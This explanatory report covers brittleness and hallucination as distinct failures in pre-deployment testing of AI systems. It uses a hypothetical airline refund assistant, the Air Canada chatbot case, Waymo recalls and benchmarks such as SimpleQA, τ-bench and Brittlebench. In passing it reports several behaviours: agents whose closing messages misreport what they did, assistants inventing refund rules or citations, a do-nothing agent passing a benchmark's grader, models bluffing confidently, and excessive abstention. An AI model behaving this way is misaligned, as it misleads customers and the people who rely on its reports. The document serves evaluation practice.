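# Brittleness and Hallucination as Distinct Failures in Pre-Deployment Testing

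## What accuracy measures and what a test before release must decide

A brittle artificial intelligence (AI) system handles one case correctly but gets a similar case wrong. A system that hallucinates produces content with no basis in its source material or in fact. Developers and outside evaluators look for both failures in pre-deployment testing, the checks an organisation runs before it lets people use a system. The usual result is accuracy, the share of test questions the system answers correctly. But the people who decide whether to release a system care about questions that weren't in the test, and a system with high accuracy may still have either fault.

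### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing. Given a piece of text, called the prompt, the trained model computes a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. To produce a reply, software picks one fragment at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is called sampling, and it means the same prompt can produce different answers.

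*Why language models hallucinate*, a 2025 paper, gives an example in which an open-source model was asked for the birthday of the researcher Adam Tauman Kalai and told to respond only if the date was known. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Engineers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. Some variation remains even at temperature zero, partly because of the way providers process requests in batches, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a joint guide by nine countries and the European Union. Testers therefore often run the same question several times, and each attempt is called a trial.

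Many products now build a language model into an agent, a system that uses tools such as a web browser or a booking database, works in a loop, and chooses its own next step towards a goal. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, notes that anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and the surrounding software together, and that an agent's closing message may not match what it did. A good result with one set of instructions and tools is therefore weak evidence about the same model with another set. An agent may also report that a flight is booked when the database holds no reservation.

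### An airline's assistant

A hypothetical airline wants to release a customer-service assistant. The assistant is an agent that can look up bookings and pay out refunds, and its prompt includes the airline's refund policy. Under the policy, the cheapest ticket, the Saver, is refundable only within 24 hours of purchase.

A customer who bought a Saver ticket last week asks, "Can I get a refund on my Saver ticket?" The assistant correctly answers no. Another customer in the same position types, "have to call off my trip, bought a saver last week, do i get the money back", and the assistant answers yes. The wording is different, but nothing that affects the answer has changed. This is brittleness, which means that a system succeeds on one case but fails on a nearby case it should also handle.

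A third customer has fallen ill and asks about the same kind of ticket. The assistant replies that, under the airline's medical waiver rule, Saver tickets are refundable if the airline receives a doctor's letter within 30 days. The airline has no such rule. This is hallucination, which means generated content that contradicts its source or is unsupported by it, or that is false or unfounded but presented as fact.

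In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal considered the case of a customer who had booked flights after a grandmother's death, relying on a reply from the chatbot on Air Canada's website. According to the reply, people who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's page on bereavement travel ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave customers. The tribunal disagreed, holding that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. The airline never disclosed how the chatbot worked, so the case is not evidence about language models, but it is relevant to the release decision because the company had to pay for its system's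 false statement.

Both failures also occur outside text. An image classifier may recognise an object in one photograph and miss it in a slightly different one, a speech recogniser may transcribe words that nobody spoke, and a driving system may fail to recognise a road sign with a sticker on it. But most of the recent measurements concern language models and agents.

### Items, graders and scores

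To test the assistant, the airline needs items, which are test questions or tasks, each with a rule for grading the response. A benchmark is a fixed set of items that many teams can run on many systems. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. One example in the paper is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The reference answer, which is the answer treated as correct in grading, is Michio Sugeno.

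Reference answers can be wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the benchmark's items are faulty, partly because some questions are ambiguous and some websites contradict each other.

Testing agents requires a more elaborate set-up. The closest public equivalent to a test of the invented assistant is *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer service agents. Researchers still use it. For example, *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, reports results on it. In *τ-bench*, a second program simulates the customer. The agent converses with this program, must follow the company's written policy, and can query or change a database. The airline part has 50 tasks covering bookings, changes, cancellations and refunds.

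Code, people or a judge model can grade test results. A short piece of code can compare a response with the reference answer, or the final state of a database with the correct one. Code is fast and cheap, but it may reject a good answer that is worded unexpectedly. Human graders are slow and expensive. A judge model, which is a language model used to grade another system's output, falls between the two in speed and cost. On SimpleQA, the judge model receives both the response and the reference answer, and marks the response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Judge models can handle free text, but they make mistakes and may grade the same response differently on a second run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators check a sample of their grades against human judgement.

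The choice of grading rule matters because some rules pass agents that haven't done the task. On τ-bench, the grader checks the database and, for some tasks, searches the replies for required text. Suppose a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A competent agent looks up the ticket and refuses, leaving the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. A grader that looked only at the database would also pass the invented assistant if it cited its medical waiver rule but paid out no money.

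Grading sorts responses into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in which the system declines to answer or says it does not know. Suppose the airline's testers run 500 items and get 460 correct answers, 30 wrong ones and 10 abstentions. Accuracy is the share of all items, including abstentions, that the system answered correctly, here 92%. The error rate is the share it answered wrongly, here 6%, and the abstention rate is the remaining 2%.

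Two systems with almost the same accuracy can differ greatly in the other two figures. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article that accompanies the paper with the birthday example, compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

On accuracy alone o4-mini comes out slightly ahead, with nearly three times as many wrong answers.

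A model can also abstain too often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of factual knowledge, GPT-oss-20B declined about 56% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 about 49%. The paper warns that abstention on this scale can severely limit a model's usefulness. An airline assistant that passed every question to a human would never invent a refund rule, but the airline would have no reason to pay for it.

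### From the test set to the customers

The 92% measures how the assistant did on 500 test items, but the airline wants to know how it will do on next month's customer messages. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, an announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often report one number without stating which of the two they mean. The uncertainty around generalized accuracy is larger because a different draw of questions would have given a different score.

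The step from one to the other is an inference, and Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out its logic. Write *x* for an input, *y* for its reference answer and *f*(*x*) for the system's response. Let the loss ℓ be 0 when the response is correct and 1 when it is not. Over *n* items the average loss is

R̂ = (1/*n*) × Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

For the airline this is 40/500, or 0.08. (It includes the abstentions, so it equals 100% minus accuracy and is higher than the 6% error rate.) The quantity of interest is the expected loss on a fresh case from the same population,

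R = E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)]

where *X* and *Y* are a random input and its correct answer. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify treating the first number as an estimate of the second.

The test items must be independent of the system. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares a model that was trained on the questions to a student who received the exam paper beforehand. One remedy is to keep the items secret. NIST has begun a programme that hides its test data from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Even without a leak, the airline could break this condition if its engineers kept adjusting the assistant's instructions until it did well on the same 500 items. The usual precaution is to set some items aside until the final run. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that some kinds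 of dependence only widen the margin of error.

The items must also be independent draws from one distribution, meaning a fixed mix of inputs in which each kind appears at a set frequency. There must be enough items for the average to stabilize.

For the airline, the second condition is the harder one to meet. Suppose its staff wrote the 500 items in full sentences, using the airline's own names for its tickets. Customers typing on their phones in a hurry write "call off my trip". If no item is worded like that, the test cannot catch the second exchange, however many items it has. Published benchmarks have similar gaps. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) observe in *BenchBrowser* that a "poetry" benchmark may never test haikus, and they built a search tool that shows which items a benchmark contains for a given use.

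Even when all three conditions hold, the estimate covers only the population that the items came from. If the assistant's users differ from that population, somebody has to argue that the difference does not matter. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) collects cases where such a difference mattered. Image classifiers did worse on newly collected pictures than on ImageNet, the standard benchmark. Programs for detecting pneumonia performed differently across hospitals, and there was evidence that they could use hospital-specific information.

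Conversation makes the problem worse because a customer's next message depends partly on the assistant's last reply, which a fixed list of questions can't capture. According to the paper, though, a bounded workflow may support a defensible model of future inputs, and a refund desk is close to the best case. It has a short written policy, few ticket types and, at most airlines, years of old customer messages to draw test items from.

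Suppose the airline has done all this well and 92% is a fair estimate for next month. It still has to decide what to do about the other 8%. If the failures all concern group bookings, the airline can send those to its staff and release the assistant for everything else. If any customer may get a wrong answer depending on how they phrase a question, the airline can't separate the failures this way. Accuracy is the same in both cases. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about agents in general, citing one that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". Its tests of 15 models on two benchmarks showed that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, which includes consistency between runs and stable performance under rewording.

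The kind of failure matters too. A wrong "no" may lead an annoyed customer to phone the airline, while an invented rule may lead to a payout, as it did for Air Canada. Average accuracy counts both errors equally. The airline can release the assistant to everyone, limit it to baggage and seating questions, or hold it back. To decide, the airline needs to know which questions the assistant gets wrong and what the wrong answers contain.

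## What brittleness is

The airline's assistant gave two customers in the same position opposite answers about a refund. To call this brittleness, a tester has to identify a case that the system passes, a relation that makes another case nearby, and the relation that should hold between the two responses. The assistant passed on the first message. The second message is nearby because it asks about the same kind of ticket, bought at the same time, in different words. The two answers should therefore agree.

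As before, *x* is an item and *f*(*x*) is the system's response. Let *t* be an alteration, such as a misspelling. The altered item *t*(*x*) is a variant, meaning that the tester changed *x* in a controlled way and so knows the correct response from the original. The system is brittle at *x* under *t* when *f*(*x*) is correct and *f*(*t*(*x*)) is wrong. A flip is a change from correct to wrong or from wrong to correct.

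Because the definition includes *t*, calling a model brittle without specifying *t* is incomplete. A model may handle typos but fail when someone renames a database column.

### Four kinds of nearness

| What changes | Example at the airline | How the responses should relate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The same message, sent five times | The same answer every time |
| Wording or formatting | "Can I get a refund on my Saver ticket?" becomes "do i get the money back on a saver" | The same answer |
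| Surroundings | The booking database now has "date of sale" where it had "purchase date" | The same answer |
| A fact that matters | "I bought it last week" becomes "I bought it this morning" | The answer changes from no to yes |

Sampling can make an agent respond differently to the same input, so it is worth running each input more than once. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish between variation in whether an agent succeeds, which steps it takes and in what order, and how much time and money it uses. The definition of brittleness covers only success, but the steps can still matter to the airline. An assistant that always refuses correctly but only sometimes looks up the booking is hard to audit.

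Testers who change a prompt's wording need a rule for deciding whether its meaning has survived. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts an alteration if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes no information needed to reach it. The alterations include typos, split words, extra spaces, quotation marks around the prompt, and paraphrases. A judge model checked 100 samples for each pairing of a benchmark with an alteration, and three experts labelled 35 samples per pairing for the riskiest changes, such as typos and deleted words. All the crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases. The rule is looser than ordinary sameness of meaning. For example, adding an emotional phrase changes a message's tone but still counts as preserving its meaning, because the correct answer stays the same.

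A change of surroundings alters something around the request but not the request itself. A customer might describe her sister's wedding for two paragraphs before she asks about the refund. For agents, Rabanser and colleagues list reordered data fields, new date formats and renamed parameters in the tools the agent calls. A new date format can make the variant unfair. If the database switches from "5 June" to "05/06", the assistant can't tell whether the date is 5 June or 6 May unless something else in the record shows which convention applies. Rabanser and colleagues put tool failures, such as a database that doesn't respond, in a separate category. When a tool fails, the agent has to retry or find another route rather than carry on as before.

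Other edits should change the answer. Because of the 24-hour rule for Saver tickets, replacing "last week" with "this morning" makes a previously correct "no" wrong. These variants take more work because somebody must derive the new answer from the policy. The two papers' tests of wording and data format include no such variants, since both hold the correct answer fixed.

### Definitions based on limits

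Older definitions describe a region where a system works, with little mention of pairs of cases. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) is about certifying AI for aircraft, cars and other machines whose faults can kill. Lohn writes that brittleness implies that a component performs very well within some limits and breaks easily outside them. He doubted that the neural networks of the time did either.

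His objection to the first half was that the networks failed too often even under ideal conditions. The best image classifiers of 2020 had ImageNet accuracy percentages in the upper 80s, or in the upper 90s if a correct answer among their top five guesses counted. Even at the higher figure, they failed more than once per hundred uses. A system that processed ten images a second would need 99.999997% accuracy to reach aviation's lowest reliability level, one failure in a thousand hours.

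Lohn's evidence against the second half includes a test of five standard networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. He degraded the pictures in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and covered patches, at ten strengths each. Accuracy generally declined gradually, though faster for some kinds of damage than for others. He also cited published error rates for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser, and for human transcribers. On clear recordings of people reading aloud, the program got 5.15% of words wrong and the humans 5.83%. With real background noise, the program got 21.59% wrong and the humans 11.84%. The program's error rate rose more than the humans' did, though neither's performance collapsed. Lohn ran no human test on his damaged pictures, so his suggestion that image networks decline in a broadly human way has less evidence behind it. An earlier comparison that he cites found that people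 did better than the networks on most kinds of damage.

Both doubts are about averages, so they don't undermine a definition based on pairs of cases. That definition requires only that the system pass one particular case, however poor its record elsewhere. Accuracy can also decline gradually while many individual answers change from right to wrong. If accuracy on 1,000 pictures falls from 75% to 70% under slight blur, the network now gets at least 50 pictures wrong that it had right before. Those errors count as brittleness if the system ought to cope with that much blur.

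Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, wrote that brittleness occurs when an algorithm "cannot generalize or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions". Her examples can easily be turned into pairs, in which a system handles one input and fails on a similar one. A speech program understands a New Yorker but fails on the same sentence from someone in Appalachia. A car's vision system finds a clean lane marking but loses it under patchy snow, or misses a road sign partly covered by a branch. She notes that this sort of failure is an annoyance when a telephone menu mishears a caller but can kill in a car.

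Her definition gives no way to tell which assumptions are too narrow. An airline's refund assistant that can't plan a holiday also fails outside a narrow set of assumptions, but no airline would object. The clause about cases that the system should also handle provides a way to tell, and to apply it the tester has to say what the system is for.

### Difficulty, distance and attack

Suppose a customer paid for half a ticket with air miles, changed the flight twice and now wants a refund. The assistant gets this wrong in all ten wordings that the testers try. The item is hard for the assistant, and rewording it won't help the customer. Romanou and colleagues separate this kind of difficulty from sensitivity to wording by splitting the variation in a model's results into two parts. One part comes from items, like this refund request, that the model gets consistently right or consistently wrong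 across variants. The other comes from items whose outcome changes with the wording.

Failure on an input far from the system's task is also different from brittleness. If someone asks the airline's refund assistant about customs rules for shipping a racehorse, a bad answer shows that the question is outside the assistant's job, but doesn't show how stable the assistant is on refunds. The answer may still be dangerous, and the airline may want the assistant to recognise such questions and pass them on.

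No formula defines which inputs count as nearby. Lohn mentions several mathematical distances between a sample and a body of data, then suggests that rough grades, from "in-distribution" to "very far" outside it, may be more useful to certifiers. A certifier would estimate how often the system will meet each grade in use and set a required level of performance for it. The airline could grade misspelled messages the same way. A message with two typos is routine, while one in which every third word is unreadable is rare, and the system should respond to it by asking the customer to write again.

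Lohn argues that deliberate attack is partly separate from brittleness, because people don't call a car brittle just because someone could drain its brake fluid.

### Waymo's gates and chains

A recall by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, offers a real test of the definition. In May 2025 the company recalled software that had run on 1,212 vehicles, after some of them hit chains, gates and similar barriers. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists seven collisions between December 2022 and April 2024 and nine more between February and December 2024, none of which injured anybody. Waymo had finished installing new software across the fleet on 26 December 2024, so the recall required no further repair. Waymo says the update made such collisions much less likely.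 NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025, citing this recall and an earlier one over a utility pole, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

Some evidence suggests that the cars should have avoided the chains. In a letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), NHTSA noted that several incidents involved clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid. That remark covers the whole investigation, which also included parked vehicles, so it may not apply to every chain.

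The passed case is harder to find because the recall report doesn't count the gates and chains at which the cars stopped properly, and it lists the cause as "not reported". A car that stops for an ordinary gate but drives into a thin chain is brittle, whereas a car that has never been able to detect chains lacks that ability. Sixteen known collisions in two years of driving suggest that the fleet handled most barriers correctly, but the filing doesn't confirm this, so the recall fits the definition only in part.

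A later example, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), comes closer. It describes Waymo cars that, on higher-speed roads, may slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that they might be unable to cross. The restriction to faster roads suggests that the cars do stop for the same hazard on slower ones. If so, all three parts of brittleness are present: the cars stop on slower roads, the surroundings change, and the response changes when it should have stayed the same.

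### Three hard cases

If the assistant answers one message correctly in 80% of identical runs, it is brittle, even though the input never changes. Run-to-run consistency can't define brittleness, though, because a system that is wrong every time is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues score each task's consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. A task solved in 80% of runs scores 0.36, and so does one solved in 20%.

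The same variation can look like sensitivity to wording. If rewording a message has no effect and each version has an 80% chance of success, a tester who runs each version once will see the original pass and the rewording fail in 16% of such comparisons (0.8 × 0.2). The tester can distinguish this from a real effect only by running both versions repeatedly. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so they describe their estimate of sensitivity to wording as an upper bound.

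An assistant can also be brittle when its answer stays the same but should change. Suppose it refuses a refund both to a customer who bought a ticket last week and to one who bought a ticket this morning, though the correct answers differ. Under the definition by pairs this assistant is brittle, because it passes one case and fails a close neighbour. It would look stable if brittleness meant that a small change in the input produces a large change in the output. An assistant that refuses every refund would also pass a test built only from rewordings of questions whose correct answer is no.

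The last case is a rewording that also confuses people. A customer who bought a Saver ticket 30 hours ago writes that she bought it "yesterday". Without the booking record, "yesterday" could mean 10 hours ago or 40, and the refund depends on which. The rewording removes information that the answer needs, so it is not a meaning-preserving change. The assistant should look up the purchase time or ask for it.

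Some of what a tester records as brittleness may be ambiguity in the text. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had language models label texts under 64 different prompts and compared how much their labels varied with how much human readers disagreed. The models' labels generally varied more on texts that people disagreed about, although the strength and even the direction of this link differed from model to model.

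### Whether people are brittle too

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, tested this by giving people and five openly available models the same altered instructions. The two tasks were rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion it describes. Each task had a base instruction and nine altered versions. The alterations included reversing the order of the answer options, misspelling an option, replacing the set of options and telling the reader to be careful. Ten paid annotators judged each text under each instruction, and no annotator saw more than one version of the same task. The models answered each combination 100 times.

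For each text, the researchers compared the distribution of answers under an altered instruction with the distribution under the base instruction. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. The divergence averaged 0.32 for people and 0.22 for the models.

The average divergences for people and models aren't comparable. The human average is higher, but it is inflated because it comes from sets of 10 answers, which vary much more by chance than the models' sets of 100, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The standard deviation across conditions is more informative, at 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models. In the offensiveness task, changing a conjunction in the instruction moved the models' answers by 0.03 to 0.10, while changing how finely the options divided the scale moved them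 by 0.35 to 0.57. The corresponding human figures were 0.31 and 0.35, so most of the human divergence looks like noise that was present whatever the instruction said.

Eight of the 18 altered instructions shifted people's answers by a statistically significant amount, including the reversed options in the offensiveness task and a misspelt option in the emotion task. The paper's conclusion that typos and reversed options disturb people less than they disturb models is therefore about degree. It also rests on tests of fairly small open models and no commercial ones.

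Both tasks call for judgement and have no single correct answer, so a shift in this experiment is not a change from correct to wrong. The result is more useful as a check on test design. If careful readers also change their answers when the wording changes, the same behaviour in a model is only weak evidence of a fault.

### Causes

One cause of brittleness is reliance on accidental cues. Training adjusts a model to fit its examples, so the model can learn any pattern that improves the fit, whether or not it is relevant to the question. For example, the airline's assistant might be trained on old messages in which customers who wrote in lower case had mostly used the phone app, which sold mainly refundable tickets. The assistant could learn to associate lower case with a yes. It would do well on similar messages but then promise a refund to the Saver customer who wrote "do i get the money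 back". The pneumonia programs that could use hospital-specific information could also have learned to rely on accidental cues.

Cummings gives a related account of brittleness in image recognition. The vision algorithms she describes break a picture into edges, the lines where light meets dark, and learn which clusters of edges go with which object. Snow on a lane marking changes the edges. A human driver can infer from experience where the marking runs, but she argued that machine learning had no such ability. Engineers usually respond by collecting more pictures of snowy roads, but she doubted that they could collect pictures for every new sensor and kind of weather.

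Brittleness may also come from memorised wording. A model that was trained on a test question and its answer may reproduce the answer by continuing the familiar text. When the question is reworded, the model can no longer rely on that text and has to work out the answer.

Misspellings also change the tokens a model receives. Tokens are the words and word fragments of a fixed vocabulary. Software cuts the text into tokens and gives the model a number for each one. "Refund" might be a single token, while "refnud" might become "ref", "n" and "ud". The model then gets a different sequence of numbers and doesn't see the two swapped letters that a person would, so it has to have learned from other misspellings that the two sequences mean the same thing.

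Romanou and colleagues' results help distinguish between these last two explanations. On average over six benchmarks, the worst of the word-level changes (typos, spacing and the like) lowered accuracy by about 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. The worst of the paraphrases lowered it by 0.4 and 5.7 points. If memorised wording were the main cause, paraphrases should do more harm than typos, because they usually replace far more of the wording. The results fit trouble with tokens better, particularly for Claude, but they aren't proof, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have put the questions into a form that is easy for other models.

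Numerical non-determinism affects only repeated runs of the identical input. A computer stores numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the two small numbers are added first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. A language model performs an enormous number of such additions for every token, and their order can depend on how the provider groups incoming requests. The resulting differences are tiny, but they matter when two candidate tokens are almost tied, such as "yes" and "no" at the start of a reply. One rounding error can then determine which token ranks first, and the rest of the reply follows from it. Such near-ties help explain the variation that remains at temperature zero.

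## What hallucination is

Hallucination is a mismatch between an answer and something outside the answer, so anyone who calls a statement a hallucination has to name what they compared it with. For example, an airline's assistant told a sick customer that a medical waiver rule makes Saver tickets refundable with a doctor's letter. A tester can see the fault without rewording the question, because the refund policy contains no such rule.

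### Supplied text and the world

A faithfulness hallucination contradicts or is not supported by material the system was given, such as a document or a database record. The waiver rule is an example, because the policy was in the assistant's prompt. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives another. A source paragraph places the Nile's origin in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but a model's summary places it in the mountain ranges of central Africa.

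A factuality hallucination conflicts with facts about the world or has no basis in them. In another of the survey's examples, a user asks how the construction of the Eiffel Tower affected the environment, and the model replies that it drove the "Parisian tiger" to extinction. No such animal is known to have existed. Because the model was not given a source document, the tester has to check the answer against outside sources, which is harder for fabrications than for contradictions. A tester can use an encyclopedia to refute the claim that Thomas Edison developed the first telephone, but won't find an entry on the Parisian tiger.

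Researchers still use this division, for example in the broad survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). Huang and colleagues define the faithfulness category more broadly than this report does. They include a model that answers "The capital of France is Paris" when the user wanted the question translated into Spanish. The answer is true, so this is better described as a failure to follow an instruction.

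Sometimes a tester can check an answer against two sources that disagree. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asked where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone testing summaries might mark this wrong because it contradicts the passage, while someone testing general knowledge might mark it right.

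Liu and colleagues want testers to settle such questions in advance by writing down three choices. The reference world *W* is whatever counts as the truth, such as a document, a database or the current state of a web page. The view *V* is the part of *W* that the model can see. The conflict policy *P* determines which source wins when two disagree. The tester then splits the response to an input *x* into separate claims and gives each claim *c* a status:

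T(*x*, *c*) ∈ {true, false, unknown}

A response is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. One of the paper's examples is an answer that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for novels about alienation and surrealism. The description of his novels is true, but Jon Fosse won the prize, so the whole response counts as a hallucination.

Under this rule, an "unknown" claim doesn't count as a hallucination, but it does under a definition that covers unsupported content. The two definitions agree when the reference is complete. If the airline's policy lists every ground for a refund, a ground missing from the list is false. But a newspaper article doesn't list everything that happened that day, so a detail missing from it may still be true.

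### "Intrinsic" and "extrinsic"

Many papers use an older pair of labels, intrinsic and extrinsic. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. In one of their examples, a news article gives 2019 as the year US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine, but the summary gives 2021, so the error is intrinsic. In another, the summary of a news article about COVID-19 vaccines adds that China has already started clinical trials. This is extrinsic because the article doesn't mention China. Ji and colleagues note that extrinsic content may be true and even helpful.

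These definitions suit summarising, where there is always a source, but chatbots often get a question with no document attached. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark, therefore keeps the terms but defines extrinsic hallucination relative to the model's training data and intrinsic hallucination relative to its input. Three people worked on both papers, so the conflicting definitions don't come from rival schools.

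Other researchers have since used the words differently again. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, apply "extrinsic" to statements that are false about the real world, and cite Ji and colleagues' survey for this meaning. The sentence about China shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose that it is true:

| Paper | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | The China sentence |
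|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Contradicts the source | The source neither supports nor contradicts it | Extrinsic |
| Huang and colleagues | Contradicts the source | Neither the source nor outside knowledge can verify it | Neither, once an outside source confirms it |
| Bang and colleagues | Contradicts the input or lacks support in it | Inconsistent with the training data | Intrinsic |
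| Yona and colleagues | Contradicts the source | False about the world | Neither |

*Text Generation* (2024), a literature review, classifies text that is unfaithful to the training data as "intrinsic" hallucination, whereas Bang and colleagues call it "extrinsic". *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, keeps the 2022 meanings. A developer who reports an "extrinsic hallucination rate" without defining the term therefore tells the reader very little.

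Bang and colleagues made the change because judging truth requires a source outside the model, and people may dispute what that source says, whereas the training data and the input are fixed. But most outsiders can't inspect a model's training data. The benchmark itself uses Wikipedia as a stand-in, on the assumption that the most advanced models trained on it. An airline that buys a model is in the same position, but it can read its own refund policy and check facts about its flights, so it can apply the labels "faithfulness" and "factuality".

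*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects that this pair mixes up the cause of an error with the standard for judging it. If the supplied text gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the model answers 1998, the answer is correct but unfaithful. The paper instead separates contradictions of the input from gaps in the model's knowledge. That may help an engineer who can examine the model's internals, but a tester who sees only the answer can't observe the cause.

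### Errors, lies, fiction and old facts

Some wrong outputs contain no false statement. Suppose a customer asks for a cash refund and the assistant issues travel credit instead, then accurately reports what it did. The assistant has made a mistake, but it hasn't hallucinated. Liu and colleagues distinguish hallucinations from such failures, where the system has the facts right but acts badly. Other errors are too obvious to mislead anyone. The OpenAI paper with the birthday example treats hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, which are one kind of error, and gives the greeting "Greatings. How kan eye help?" as an example of another kind.

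Yona and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for errors stated confidently. They wouldn't call the reply a hallucination if the assistant had written that a doctor's letter might help but that the customer should check. They add that hedging has to match the system's actual uncertainty. If every answer carries a warning, the customer can't tell which answers are less reliable.

Lying means saying something you believe is false in order to deceive, and a hallucinated answer doesn't show any such belief. Yona and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which models learned to confess deliberate safety violations but didn't extend this to hallucinations. They conclude that a model can't report an error it has no internal sign of. A more mundane explanation is that training on one kind of confession didn't carry over to another.

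Bluffing is harder to classify. A model may have some internal signal that it is uncertain and still answer confidently because its training rewarded confidence. Liu and colleagues put this in a separate category of incentive errors. Yet their formal definition depends only on the claims in the text, and they later write that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world can still hallucinate through overconfidence. A tester who has only the text can't tell a false bluff from an innocent mistake, so it makes sense to count both as hallucinations.

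A system that writes a story about a talking aeroplane at a child's request isn't hallucinating, because it doesn't present the story's false sentences as fact. It can still hallucinate when summarising fiction, for example by saying that Sherlock Holmes lives in Downing Street, because this contradicts the story being summarised.

People disagree about whether an outdated answer is a hallucination. Bang and colleagues imagine a model whose training data ends in September 2023. A user asks about the latest Summer Olympics, and the model names the Tokyo Games of 2021. By the end of 2024, the right answer was Paris. They call this a factual error but not a hallucination, since the answer agrees with the training data. It would be a hallucination under a definition that includes any false statement presented as fact. Testers should at least record such answers separately because the remedy is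 different. Access to recent information would correct the Olympics answer, but it wouldn't stop a model from inventing a rule when the correct one is already in its prompt.

### Hard cases

Bang and colleagues also describe a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the Games took place according to the document and the model answers "Paris", the answer is true but unfaithful to the document. The answer "Mars" is faithful, and it says nothing false about the world as long as the model makes clear that it is reporting what the document says. If the model simply states that the Games took place on Mars, it is still faithful to the document but commits a factuality hallucination. Similarly, an assistant with last year's refund policy in its prompt would pass a faithfulness test but give customers wrong answers until somebody replaced the policy.

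A true addition to a summary is a milder case. Suppose the assistant summarises the refund policy and correctly adds that the airline's phone line is open all night, which the policy doesn't mention. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) used model responses in which human annotators had marked unsupported passages, and counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a marked passage, even a true one. This rule is strict, but the airline can't tell from the policy whether an addition is true, and some additions will be false.

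If a model without any information about Kalai's birthday picks a date at random, it will be right about once in 365 attempts. That lucky answer is not a hallucination under Liu and colleagues' rule, because the claim is true, but it is under a definition that includes unfounded statements, because the model had no basis for the date. A tester who marks only that answer will give it full credit, whereas three attempts that produced three different dates would show that the model was guessing.

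An otherwise correct answer still counts as a hallucination if it contains one false claim, such as an invented citation. For example, the assistant may be right to tell a customer that a week-old Saver ticket is not refundable, but cite "section 14.3 of our conditions of carriage", which does not exist. A grader that looks only for the word "no" would pass this answer.

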